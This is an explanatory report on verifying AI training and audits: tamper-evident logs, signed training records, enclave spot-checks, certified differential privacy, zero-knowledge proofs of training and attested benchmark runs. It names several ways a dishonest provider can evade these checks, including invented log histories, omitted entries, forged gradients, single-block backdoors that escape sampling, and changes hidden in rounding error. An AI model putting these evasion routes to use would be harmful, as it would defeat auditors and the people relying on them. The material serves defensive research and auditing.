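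Accuracy barely changed, but on the medical datasets, sensitivity (the share of patients the model correctly identifies) rose from 84.4% to 85.4% on ABIDE and from 89.6% to 91.8% on ADHD-200. Specificity, the equivalent share for healthy people, fell by 1.1 points on both. The paper describes these differences as within one standard deviation, but its table lists a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for sensitivity on ABIDE, where the difference was 1 point. The shifts may still be ordinary variation between runs.

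The contribution scores on CIFAR-10 looked sensible. A randomly chosen deer picture had scores between +8.85 and +12.14 for other deer pictures, and around −1.6 for pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

None of these tests involved a language model. The computation needed for the scores grows with the product of the number of checkpoints, predictions to explain, training samples and parameters. The timings for a small image classifier therefore give little indication of how long full scoring would take for a model with billions of parameters.

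### What the matching roots establish

After each run, Chen and colleagues recomputed the Merkle roots from the stored log files, and every root matched the one on the blockchain. They conclude that "no events have been lost or modified since anchoring". This is a fair conclusion, and it applies only to losses and changes after anchoring. The roots cover only the entries that the hooks wrote, so a match cannot show whether the hooks recorded every event.

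The researchers also retrieved a full history, from arrival to prediction, for each of the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. Because CIFAR-10 is public, anyone can compare its contents with the log and confirm that no photograph in the official collection lacks a history. An auditor of the letter-writing company could do the same with letters-A, given the approved file, but this check would not reveal that the program had also read letters-B.

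The paper says of its blockchain step that "Verification requires no trust in the pipeline operator". The explanation that follows covers only one check, in which anyone with an entry and its Merkle proof can recompute the root and compare it with the public one. That check works without trusting the operator, but readers must still trust the operator to have recorded the entry truthfully and left no others out.

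The paper's conclusion acknowledges that FG-Trac does not address operators who bypass or suppress logging before commitment. People can therefore check the records in the log, but they depend on the operator to make those records in the first place. The paper also presents FG-Trac as a way for individuals to verify whether and how a developer used their data, which requires both complete logging and reliable checking. A participant who finds her record in the log has good evidence that nobody has changed the entry since anchoring. If she finds no record, she cannot tell whether the developer did not use her data or trained on it without logging.

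### AuditableLLM's record of each update

Li and colleagues designed AuditableLLM for companies that keep changing a language model after its initial training. A company might teach the model a new task, correct an error, or use unlearning to try to remove the influence of particular data, for example after a customer requests deletion under European privacy law.

Their experiments use LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of the parameters. At step t, the adapter changes from θ(t−1) to θ(t), and AuditableLLM computes a digest of the difference, Δθ(t). The record for the step contains five items:

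- an identifier for the operation, which can include the customer on whose behalf the provider made the change
- a description, μ(t), such as the type of update, a label for the data and the reason
- the digest of the parameter change, H(Δθ(t))
- the previous digest in the chain, h(t−1)
- the time, τ(t).

The new chain digest is then

h(t) = H( h(t−1) ‖ H( μ(t) ‖ H(Δθ(t)) ‖ τ(t) ) ).

The log contains neither the training data nor the parameters themselves, so a company can show it to an outsider without revealing the model.

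The auditor checks the log as follows:

1. Start from a digest that the auditor already trusts, which is either the fixed starting value or a checkpoint from an earlier audit.
2. Read the next record and compare the previous digest stored in it with the one expected. Reject the log if they differ.
3. If the model's parameters before and after the update are available, recompute the change, hash it and compare the result with the record. Reject the log if they differ.
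4. Hash the description, the digest of the change and the time, join the result to the previous chain digest and hash again. This gives the digest to expect in the next record.
5. Return to step 2 until no records remain, then accept the log.

Only step 3 involves the model. It lets the auditor confirm that the logged change matches the difference between two versions of the model, but not that the data label in the description is correct. The step is optional, and Li and colleagues assume elsewhere that auditors cannot access the provider's parameters. Without it, the auditor only checks the log against itself, much as the function verify_log does in the audit-trail prototype.

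A fuller audit also tests the model's behaviour, for instance whether it still performs well after an update or whether deleted data still affects its output. If both parts of the audit succeed, the auditor signs a certificate that includes the latest chain digest. The certificate also helps later audits because it puts a copy of that digest outside the provider's control.

### Tests on a film-rating model

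Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to predict how many stars a person would give a film. They used a version of the public MovieLens dataset with 100,000 ratings by 610 users. They ran everything on one workstation with an RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

Over 1,000 training steps, logging added 3.4 milliseconds a step and lengthened the run from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds (5.7%). The log was 0.61 MB, or 0.15 MB compressed, and an auditor could check it in about 0.04 seconds. Computing digests took 97.1% of the added training time. Hashing takes longer for a larger input, and a company that updated all the parameters instead of a small adapter would have far more data to hash at each step. The paper nevertheless describes the total overhead of logging as independent of model size.

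To test the chain, the researchers used a log of 1,000 records and ran 20 trials each of deleting a record, changing the order and corrupting a digest. The verifier found the first invalid record every time. This result follows from the mathematics of hash chains, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works.

Logging hardly affected the model's accuracy, which was 0.5539 without logging and 0.5524 with it, against 0.2041 before fine-tuning. An auditor therefore could not tell from the model's accuracy whether logging had been on. Li and colleagues suggest that regular tests of a model's behaviour might point to unrecorded updates if its performance shifted unexpectedly, but they did not test this.

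In AuditableLLM's unlearning experiment, the log also correctly recorded that unlearning had taken place, even though the model retained some trace of the deleted data. The researchers marked a tenth of the training data for deletion, fine-tuned a model on all of the data, and then applied an unlearning method, which AuditableLLM logged step by step. They then ran a membership inference attack, which tries to guess whether a given example was in the training data. The attack scored 0.66 before unlearning and 0.59 afterwards, where 0.5 is random guessing. It scored 0.54 against a model retrained without the deleted data.

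### Deleting an entry and inventing a history

Li and colleagues state their assumptions about the provider more fully than Chen and colleagues do. They assume the provider is honest-but-curious and might later rewrite or remove an entry, or present an outdated log as the current one.

Suppose the company removes record 412 from a log of 1,000. Record 413 still contains the digest computed after record 412. The auditor now reads record 413 right after record 411, so they expect the digest from record 411 and reject the log when it doesn't match. If the company also recomputes the later digests, the auditor needs a copy of the original final digest to detect the removal.

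Li and colleagues distinguish this from a fully malicious provider, who could train a model entirely offline and then present an invented log as its true history. The log would be valid in form and consistent with the final parameters. They call this a "fake history" and do not try to rule it out.

The auditor's algorithm accepts such a log because it checks only whether the records agree with each other. Deleting records breaks an existing chain, which the auditor detects, but an invented history has no earlier version to conflict with. Comparing the log with the finished model would not expose the invention either, since the log in the paper's example fits that model.

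FG-Trac does not address an operator who omits events from the log, and AuditableLLM does not address one who fabricates the entire log. Both exclusions follow from the assumption that the logging code ran whenever training did. Li and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, saying that their assurances hold only if the provider has actually built the audit layer into its training and unlearning.

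FG-Trac's anchoring protects it better against a history invented afterwards. AuditableLLM's basic version uses no outside notary, which the paper presents as a convenience because an auditor can check the chain without special infrastructure. But this also lets the provider set the dates in the log.

AuditableLLM accepts some evidence from customers. A customer who requests a deletion can sign a summary of the request, and the provider can store the signature in the log. The signature is meant to stop customers from later denying what they asked for. To show that the log had left out a request, a customer would need evidence from the provider, such as a signed receipt.

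Other recent designs have similar limits. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that records the documents in each batch and a commitment to the resulting parameters. Its checks establish the integrity of those records but do not verify that the training ran correctly. *Aegon* (2026) tracks AI companies' access to published content using receipts signed by secure hardware in mobile phones, but it cannot guarantee a complete record if the platform is adversarial.

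### The remedies that the papers name

Both papers name ways to deal with the operators they exclude, and neither builds any of them.

| Remedy | Named by | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves or hardware attestation | Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues | Evidence of which program wrote the entries |
| Secure training infrastructure | Chen and colleagues | Depends on the design, which the paper does not specify |
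| Trusted time-stamping | Li and colleagues | Evidence that entries existed by a certain date |
| Proof-of-learning | Li and colleagues | A link between saved versions of the model and real training steps |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Li and colleagues | Proof that the stated computation took place, without revealing the data |

Time-stamping is the easiest remedy to add. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, computes Merkle roots over batches of records and has an outside service seal each root with the time. Under EU law, a seal from a qualified provider carries a legal presumption of integrity. FG-Trac's blockchain already serves much the same purpose, which may be why Chen and colleagues do not list time-stamping among their remedies. Like anchoring, time-stamping does not stop an operator who prepares false entries in advance.

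Hardware attestation is the only remedy that both papers name. It could expose an operator who removes the logging hook, but not one who trains on a machine that produces no attestation.

Proofs of training check the model's updates instead of the machine that computed them. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a zero-knowledge proof can certify that each update followed from the committed data and parameters. If a regulator required such a proof for every released model, a company could not simply substitute an invented log. The difficulty is the time these proofs take. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, whereas an ordinary training step took 0.06 seconds for Li and colleagues' model, which is about a hundred times larger.

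Some versions of proof-of-learning need less computation, but Li and colleagues note that later studies found many of its variants open to attack. Liu and Sharma's method, which records a fingerprint of the model at every step and replays a small sample of steps, lengthened training by at most 19% for a two-billion-parameter model. Its fast version depends on the trainer being unable to alter disguised software running on the trainer's own machine.

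K-Veritas, a tool already in use, takes the smaller step of keeping the signing key away from the operator. Keita and Homan (2026) built it for researchers who report results from training runs, and present it in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. The researcher starts the training program through an observer, a separate program that hashes the source code and printed output and measures processor and memory use every second. When the run ends, the observer sends a single digest of these records to an outside service, which signs it. The researcher never has the key, so they cannot sign a different record later. The service also registers every run under the observer, including failed ones, which makes it harder to report only the best of many attempts.

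Keita and Homan acknowledge that the observer does not record runs that take place entirely outside it, and that a compromised operating system can feed it false measurements. They argue that K-Veritas is still worthwhile because inventing results would require real computation or a compromised operating system, whereas now it takes only a text editor. They plan to add hardware-backed attestation next.

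## Controlled platforms and enclaves for training: AIBoMGen, AFTUNE and TEE-certified privacy

K-Veritas keeps the signing key away from researchers but leaves them in control of the machine and the training code. With AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, developers control none of the three. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared platform where developers submit training jobs but cannot access the computers that run them. The platform observes each job and signs a record of it, called an AI bill of materials after the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program.

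### A signed record for every training job

A developer sends the platform a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs. One of the platform's workers then handles the job in a container, an isolated environment with its own software:

1. The worker downloads the input files.
2. It runs a fixed training program and notes the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
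3. It hashes the inputs, the finished model, the test results and the logs.
4. It writes the digests into an in-toto link file and signs the file.
5. It generates the bill of materials, which refers to the link file, and signs that as well.
6. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

In-toto is an open framework for documenting how people produce software. A link file lists the files that went into one step of production and the files that came out, each with its digest. The signed link file is an in-toto attestation. Unlike remote attestation, it requires no special hardware, so its value depends on who holds the signing key.

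Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures, then hash a model they have received and see whether the digest matches. If the company with the customer letters trained its model this way and uploaded letters-B, the link file would contain the digest of letters-B, and an auditor with the digest of letters-A would see the difference.

The records cost little. The platform took about 0.4 seconds to produce one, whether the training job lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

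### Why users may not run their own code

The worker that trains the model also writes the record. If developers could run their own scripts there, a script could interfere with the recording program, and the platform would then sign a false record. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore accept only training workflows they have approved in advance. They considered instrumenting the programming environments that developers already use, but this would have allowed steps that the platform did not observe. The approved workflows so far are TensorFlow programs for classification and regression on tables and images, so the letter-writing company could not yet use the platform for a language model.

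A model file can contain code that runs when a program loads it, so banning scripts does not keep out all foreign code. AIBoMGen uses TensorFlow's safe-loading option and gives its containers few privileges. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who got past these defences could corrupt the process. They also note that the platform does not detect a dataset that is valid in form but biased or deliberately poisoned.

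These restrictions mean that an auditor must trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. The operator controls the workers, the storage and the single key that signs every record, so a dishonest operator could leave a job unrecorded or sign a record for a job that never ran. If the letter-writing company ran the platform itself, an auditor could trust the records little more than the company's own log. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the platform as a neutral third party and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it.

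AIBoMGen also suggests that each approved organisation could later control its own signing key. This would weaken the design unless the platform signed the records too, because a valid signature would no longer show that the record came from the platform.

Other systems rely on hardware to secure similar records. Atlas logs training inside Intel's TEE, and AICert ties a fine-tuned model to measurements that a security chip takes when the machine starts. Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided such hardware because of its cost, limited portability and history of security flaws, though they may later put the workers inside TEEs, which could let users run more of their own code.

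If the platform operator is honest, AIBoMGen prevents developers from suppressing events on the platform or inventing a job's history. It also exposes false entries about which files they used. It does not detect training on other equipment; the only sign of that would be a model without a bill of materials.

### The promotion gate

A missing record has consequences only if someone requires it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate, a checkpoint that a model, dataset or software package must pass before an organisation uses it for training or deploys it. The supplier provides claims about the item, such as which data and code were used to produce a model, as in-toto attestations. Each attestation contains the item's digest, so a supplier cannot reuse one model's attestation for another.

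The gate checks the signatures, scans the files for dangerous code and then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. In one example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model has no signed identity and its format can run code on loading, so the gate quarantines it and records what is missing. The supplier or the team can then repackage the model or provide the evidence. If the organisation also test-loads the model in isolation and finds suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks it.

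If a regulator or a customer ran such a gate, the letter-writing company would have to give some account of a model's training to get it through. That would make it harder to hide runs or omit records. But if the company signs its own claims, the gate cannot verify that they are true. Tan and colleagues address a different danger, in which outside suppliers send harmful or poorly documented components to an organisation that wants to keep them out. Their position paper proposes experiments but has no results yet.

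### AFTUNE: checking a provider by repeating part of its work

An auditor can verify that a provider did the work it describes by repeating that work, but not by checking a signature. Repeating all of it would take at least as much computation as the original job, so auditors of outsourced computing have long repeated a random sample instead. The provider first commits to all its results, and only then learns which ones the auditor will check.

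*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to fine-tuning. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who send training data to a cloud provider that keeps the resulting model's parameters secret. A customer might pay for three passes through 100,000 samples and receive a model that had one pass through 50,000. The provider might also start from a cheaper model or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

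A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the output of each layer, its activations, is the input to the next. During training, gradients then pass back through the layers in the opposite direction, and a program called the optimizer uses them to adjust the parameters. Recording all of this at every layer and every step would take too much storage. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, for example four layers over eight steps, and records only what happens at the edges:

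- the activations and gradients that pass between one group of layers and the next, at every step
- the parameters and the optimizer's stored values at the start and end of each group of steps.

An auditor can recompute one block without the rest of the model, because the values at the block's edges determine everything inside it. The provider stores these values and sends their digests to the customer. Saving the parameters less often reduces storage, but the provider then has to reconstruct missing values before an audit.

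After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check. An enclave on one of the provider's ordinary processors loads a block and compares the stored values with the digests the customer holds. It then runs the layers forwards and backwards, updates the parameters and compares its results with the provider's. Remote attestation lets the customer confirm that the enclave is running the right checking program. The customer learns only whether the block passed, so the parameters stay secret. The enclaves in the experiments had 16 GB of memory, too little to hold a large model but enough for a block.

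The provider computed all the digests itself, but each block's inputs are the results of neighbouring blocks, and the chain leads back to two digests the provider cannot change. One is the digest of the original model, which the provider must publish before it signs the contract, and the other is the customer's own digest of the training data. If the provider invents part of the run, the output of at least one block will not follow from its input. The published digest fixes which model the provider started from, but it does not show that this model is as good as advertised.

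### What AFTUNE leaves to sampling

Whether the customer finds the false block depends on the sample. If the provider has falsified k blocks and the customer checks a random fraction π of all blocks, the chance of finding at least one false block is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − π)^k.

Suppose a run has 1,000 blocks, of which 100 are false, and the customer checks 10, a fraction of 0.01. The formula gives a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of checking at least one false block. The exact calculation, which accounts for the customer never checking the same block twice, gives 65%.

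Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for several kinds of cheating in a run that fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 2,048 samples. Each block covers four layers and eight steps.

| What the provider does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, chosen at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, chosen at random | 87.3% |
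| Poisons a tenth of the data | 20%, chosen at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 10%, chosen from blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Alters a tenth of the parameters at one step | 50%, chosen at random | 50.0% |

A customer who checks only some of the blocks will probably catch a provider that cheats to save computing time, because the provider has to falsify many of them. But planting a backdoor may require falsifying only one block, and a customer who checks half the run has a 50% chance of missing it.

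The customer can get certainty, within the limits of the enclave and the numerical comparison, by checking every block. The Llama run has roughly 140 blocks, and the enclave took about 48 seconds per block, so a full check would need nearly two hours of enclave time for a run that took 76 seconds to train. Several enclaves could share the work, which would not occupy the provider's graphics processors (GPUs).

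Sampling works only if the provider cannot predict what the customer will check. Jin and colleagues recommend that the customer wait until all the digests have arrived before auditing. A customer who audits during training may reveal a pattern, and the provider could then cheat where checks seem less likely.

The comparison also has to allow for rounding differences between a GPU and an enclave's processor. In Jin and colleagues' training tests, the parameter changes needed to plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But when they applied the same method to a finished model's answers using bfloat16, a compact 16-bit number format, some harmful changes to the activations were no larger than ordinary rounding errors. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to audit answers.

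### The cost of AFTUNE and the failures it exposes

With a simple optimizer, AFTUNE lengthened fine-tuning by 11–28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18–36% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. Larger blocks add less time but give the customer fewer chances to find a local change. With AdamW, a common optimizer for language models that stores more values, the overhead for Llama rose from 21% to 33% at the same block size. The provider also had to store between 131 and 304 GB for a run on only 2,048 samples. Recording the models' answers to requests added 4–15% to the response time.

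Under AFTUNE, a provider cannot secretly skip part of the agreed training, because the contract fixes the number of steps and the customer would notice missing digests. Random checks can catch false entries and invented histories. If the provider trains properly but answers requests with a cheaper model, the customer can audit the answers. AFTUNE does not reveal whether the provider has also used the customer's data to train another model on separate machines.

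All of this protects the customer from the provider, but an auditor who distrusts the customer needs a further check. If the letter-writing company hired a provider and supplied letters-B as the agreed data, every block would pass. To detect the substitution, the auditor would have to compare the data digest in the contract with an independent digest of letters-A.

### Privacy training and the temptation to skip it

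Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, place the enclave inside the training loop instead of bringing it in afterwards. They want to check one particular promise, that a company trained its model with differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

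Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, and leaving δ aside, adding or removing one customer's letter can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary gradient descent in two ways. It first clips each example's gradient, shortening any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to hide the contribution of any single example.

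Noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to skip it. An image classifier that Ge and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was right 92.4% of the time without privacy and 53.5% with ε = 2. A customer who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell whether the company added the noise.

### Dividing the work between an enclave and a GPU

Running all the training inside an ordinary processor's enclave would settle the question, but in the language-model tests this took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as private training on a GPU. Some recent GPUs have their own TEEs, but many machines in use lack them. Ge and colleagues therefore send the heavy computation to an untrusted GPU.

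It would not be enough for the enclave to add noise to whatever gradients the GPU returned. The company could train a second model without privacy and then send forged gradients that steer the official model towards it. The enclave would add its noise correctly and the company would still gain some of the accuracy it had promised to give up. The protocol therefore works as follows:

1. The enclave holds the official copy of the model, the optimizer's values and the secret random seeds. It determines which examples belong to each step.
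2. The GPU computes a gradient for each of these examples, clips the gradients, averages them and commits to the result.
3. The enclave rejects the result if it is longer than clipping allows. It makes this quick check at every step.
4. The enclave secretly draws a random number and, with probability p, selects the step for a full check. It then recomputes the average gradient from the same examples and compares the two.
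5. The enclave releases the seed for that step's noise. Both sides add the same noise and update their copies of the model.

The GPU commits before the enclave decides whether to check, so the company cannot cheat only on the unchecked steps. It also cannot adjust a forged gradient to cancel the noise, because it does not yet know what the noise will be.

The enclave runs the full checks while training continues so that the GPU does not have to wait. It certifies the finished model only if every check succeeds.

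### The chance of catching a false step

Each false step escapes a full check with probability 1 − p. If the company submits M false steps that would fail such a check, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^M, so the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M.

Ge and colleagues use p = 0.1 as their main setting. For a run of 10,000 steps, the formula gives the following results.

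| False steps | Share of the run | Chance of detection, p = 0.10 | Chance of detection, p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.1% | 80.3% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 87.8% | 96.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.97% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, not their share of the run. If 0.1% of the steps are false, a run of 10,000 steps contains ten false ones, but a run of 1,000 contains only one, which the enclave would catch 10% of the time.

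Ge and colleagues accept that a company may get away with a few false training steps, but they require that cheating on 50 or more be likely to fail. In their language-model runs, 50 steps were between 0.33% and 0.89% of the total. They chose the number by trying three ways of steering the private model towards a non-private one. Fifty false steps improved performance by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. Membership inference attacks, which Li and colleagues used to test unlearning, worked no better on the steered models than on honestly trained ones.

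These tests assume that a cheating company wants a more accurate model. The paper also has a theorem about the worst case, in which the company uses its false steps to expose one particular person. With N records, T steps and M false steps, ε grows by a factor of approximately

√( 1 + (M/T) · (4N² − 1) ).

For 10,000 records and 10,000 steps, a single false step multiplies ε by about 200. An ε of 2 would become 400, which leaves practically no guarantee, and the enclave would miss the false step nine times out of ten. Ge and colleagues argue that a company that wants an accurate model has little reason to falsify a step this way, since doing so would reveal one person's data without improving the model much. That is a reasonable argument about a commercial developer, but it would not reassure a customer who had reason to fear being singled out.

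As in AFTUNE, a company could also exploit rounding differences by making many changes, each too small to fail a check. The enclave therefore keeps a running total of the differences it finds and stops the training if the total gets too large. At p = 0.1, the changes that the GPU can get past the checks add up to at most 9.5 times the clipping limit C, with 95% probability. Ge and colleagues estimate that changes of that total size would help a cheating company about as much as nine or ten fully forged steps.

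### The cost of certified privacy and its limits

Ge and colleagues measured the added time compared with private training on the GPU without any checks. They used language tasks and two sizes each of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models.

| Model and task | Added time, p = 0.10 | Added time, p = 0.15 | Time entirely inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 4.4% | 14.2% | 8.4 times the baseline |
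| GPT-2 Small, restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 6.9% | 17.7% | 9.2 times |
| RoBERTa Large, sentence comparison (MNLI) | 13.5% | 30.2% | 8.5 times |
| RoBERTa Base, sentence comparison (MNLI) | 14.9% | 26.3% | 8.0 times |

Across all the language tasks, the overhead was 4.4–14.9% at p = 0.10 and at most 30.2% at p = 0.15. The models had at most about 360 million parameters and all ran on a single GPU, so these figures are weak evidence of what the overhead would be when training a current large model on thousands of GPUs.

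Checks on CIFAR-10 took much longer, so Ge and colleagues used lower values of p. At p = 0.02, the overhead was 13.0%, and the formula gives only a 64% chance of catching 50 false steps. At p = 0.05, the overhead rose to 30.6% and the calculated chance to 92%. Steering was also harder on this task, and even 120 false steps brought little benefit at ε = 2 or 4.

The certificate gives a company little room to suppress events or invent a history, because the official model can be produced only by steps that pass through the enclave. The random checks target false gradients, the equivalent here of false log entries. The analysis covers only the gradients that the GPU submits, not any tampering by the company with the training records before they reach the enclave. The scheme also does not detect training done elsewhere, and the steering attack begins with such training, since the company has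 to train the non-private model first. If the company releases that model too, it will lack a certificate, and customers are protected only if they refuse to use models without one.

### Proof-of-learning

AFTUNE and the privacy system both fail if someone breaks into the enclave. Two other approaches need no special hardware.

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model at intervals and records which data it used between saves. A verifier then starts from one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result is close enough. This is similar to AFTUNE, except that there is no enclave between the two parties. The verifier needs a computer capable of the training and access to the parameters and data, which many companies would refuse to give.

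*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes this kind of replay as a cheap check that gives only statistical assurance. Dishonest developers could forge proofs under early schemes. A related option is to have several providers run the same job and settle any disagreement by examining the step where their results diverge. This works if at least one provider is honest, but someone has to pay for the job several times.

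### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training provides much stronger evidence, because the verifier does not have to trust the developer, a chip maker or an enclave. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents a proof that a committed model was trained correctly on a committed dataset.

The developer first commits to the data and the parameters, then rewrites the training step as a long list of equations between whole numbers. Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, and each number in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding it up. A sum of 2^n terms takes n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer must answer with a simple formula that fits the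 previous answers. A developer who started from a wrong total would almost certainly fail to keep the answers consistent. For operations that are hard to write as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

This is slow for the developer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, the system from the 2024 paper, needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Ge and colleagues cite proofs of differentially private training that take more than 1,000 times as long as the training itself, even for models with only ten million parameters.

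Researchers have proved training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, proved single steps of LoRA fine-tuning on six language models. LoRA trains only a small adapter, so the proofs do not cover training all 13 billion parameters. Each step used one training example and took from 122 seconds to prove for a model with three billion parameters to 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion model. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took less than four seconds.

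According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the plain step. At 249 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take almost three days, not counting the commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds a step, and combines the proofs of a whole run into a single proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. The survey lists the model size in those tests as not reported.

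A proof of every step rules out invented histories, skipped steps and misstated results. It still refers only to the dataset the company committed to, so an auditor would have to know that this dataset was letters-A. It also gives no information about other models the company trained without proofs.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a property of the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained.

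Such a test can provide an indirect clue, missing from the logs, about how the model was made. An auditor with a copy of letters-B could ask for the model's loss on those letters. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had seen them in training, regardless of which machine was used. This would not be conclusive, since a model can also predict a letter well because the letter resembles many others.

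## Attestable Audits: safety benchmarks run inside an enclave

Liang and colleagues' method proves how well a committed model predicts a set of texts. Safety auditors usually want to know other things, such as how often a model produces toxic text. They measure these with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running benchmarks inside an enclave, so that people can check the score without seeing the model or the test.

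A model's developer usually will not hand over its weights (the parameters), which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The auditor does not want to show the developer the test, because the developer could then train the model to pass it. Users have to trust both parties about the result. Even if they believe it, they cannot tell whether the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested. Schnabl and colleagues also assume that everything runs on rented machines whose owner might interfere.

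### Three protocols

The design's three protocols all begin the same way. An enclave starts from a published software image, generates a new key pair and publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then encrypt their files with the public key. The private key never leaves the enclave, so the cloud company that carries the files cannot read them. Schnabl and colleagues would also publish the build instructions, as Apple does for its AI cloud, so that anyone can rebuild and inspect the image.

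The first protocol, which is optional, prepares a smaller model. Enclaves often have too little memory for a full model, so the developer may need to quantize it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 GB instead of 16 GB. The developer sends the encrypted full model to the enclave, which quantizes it, hashes both versions, and returns the quantized model to the developer, also encrypted. The attestation binds the two digests and goes into a transparency log, where anyone who has the quantized model's digest can see which full model it came from.

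In the second protocol, the developer sends the compressed model, and the auditor sends audit code and test data already agreed with a regulator. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the code from interfering with the measurements. The test outputs only one aggregated score, so the developer does not see the prompts and the auditor does not see the weights. The attestation binds the score to the digest of the compressed model and a joint digest of the audit code and data, and the enclave publishes the score and the attestation in the log.

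The printed pseudocode for this step differs from the description. It includes the two digests in the signed data but leaves out the score. A working system would have to sign the score too, because otherwise whoever relays the message could change it.

In the third protocol, the model answers users' prompts inside a new enclave. Before any user sends a prompt, the enclave downloads the two earlier attestations from the log and publishes its own, which includes them and its public key. The developer then loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's digest does not match the one in the log. With each answer, the user receives another attestation, which binds the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. The enclave encrypts this attestation for the user and does not put it in the log, so the conversation stays private. If the answer is harmful, the user can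 show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Each session gets a fresh enclave with empty memory, so one user's prompts cannot leak to the next user.

Suppose the letter-writing company passes an audit and then replaces its model with a cheaper one. The new model's digest will not match the log, so the enclave will not run it. The company could serve the new model from an ordinary server instead, but users would receive no valid attestation, which they would notice only if their software checked for one.

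### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers to customers of its cloud. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4-bit precision and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

- MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects
- XSum, which asks for a short summary that the researchers then compare with a reference summary
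- ToxicChat, which contains messages from chatbot users, including some attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was toxic.

For comparison, "Attestable Audits" also ran the same compressed model on Amazon's ordinary processors without an enclave, first on a machine with the same number of cores and then on one with the same price. It ran the uncompressed 16-bit model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

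| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, same price, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave processes 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so 100,000 tokens would take it about 15 hours, compared with just over eight minutes on the GPU.

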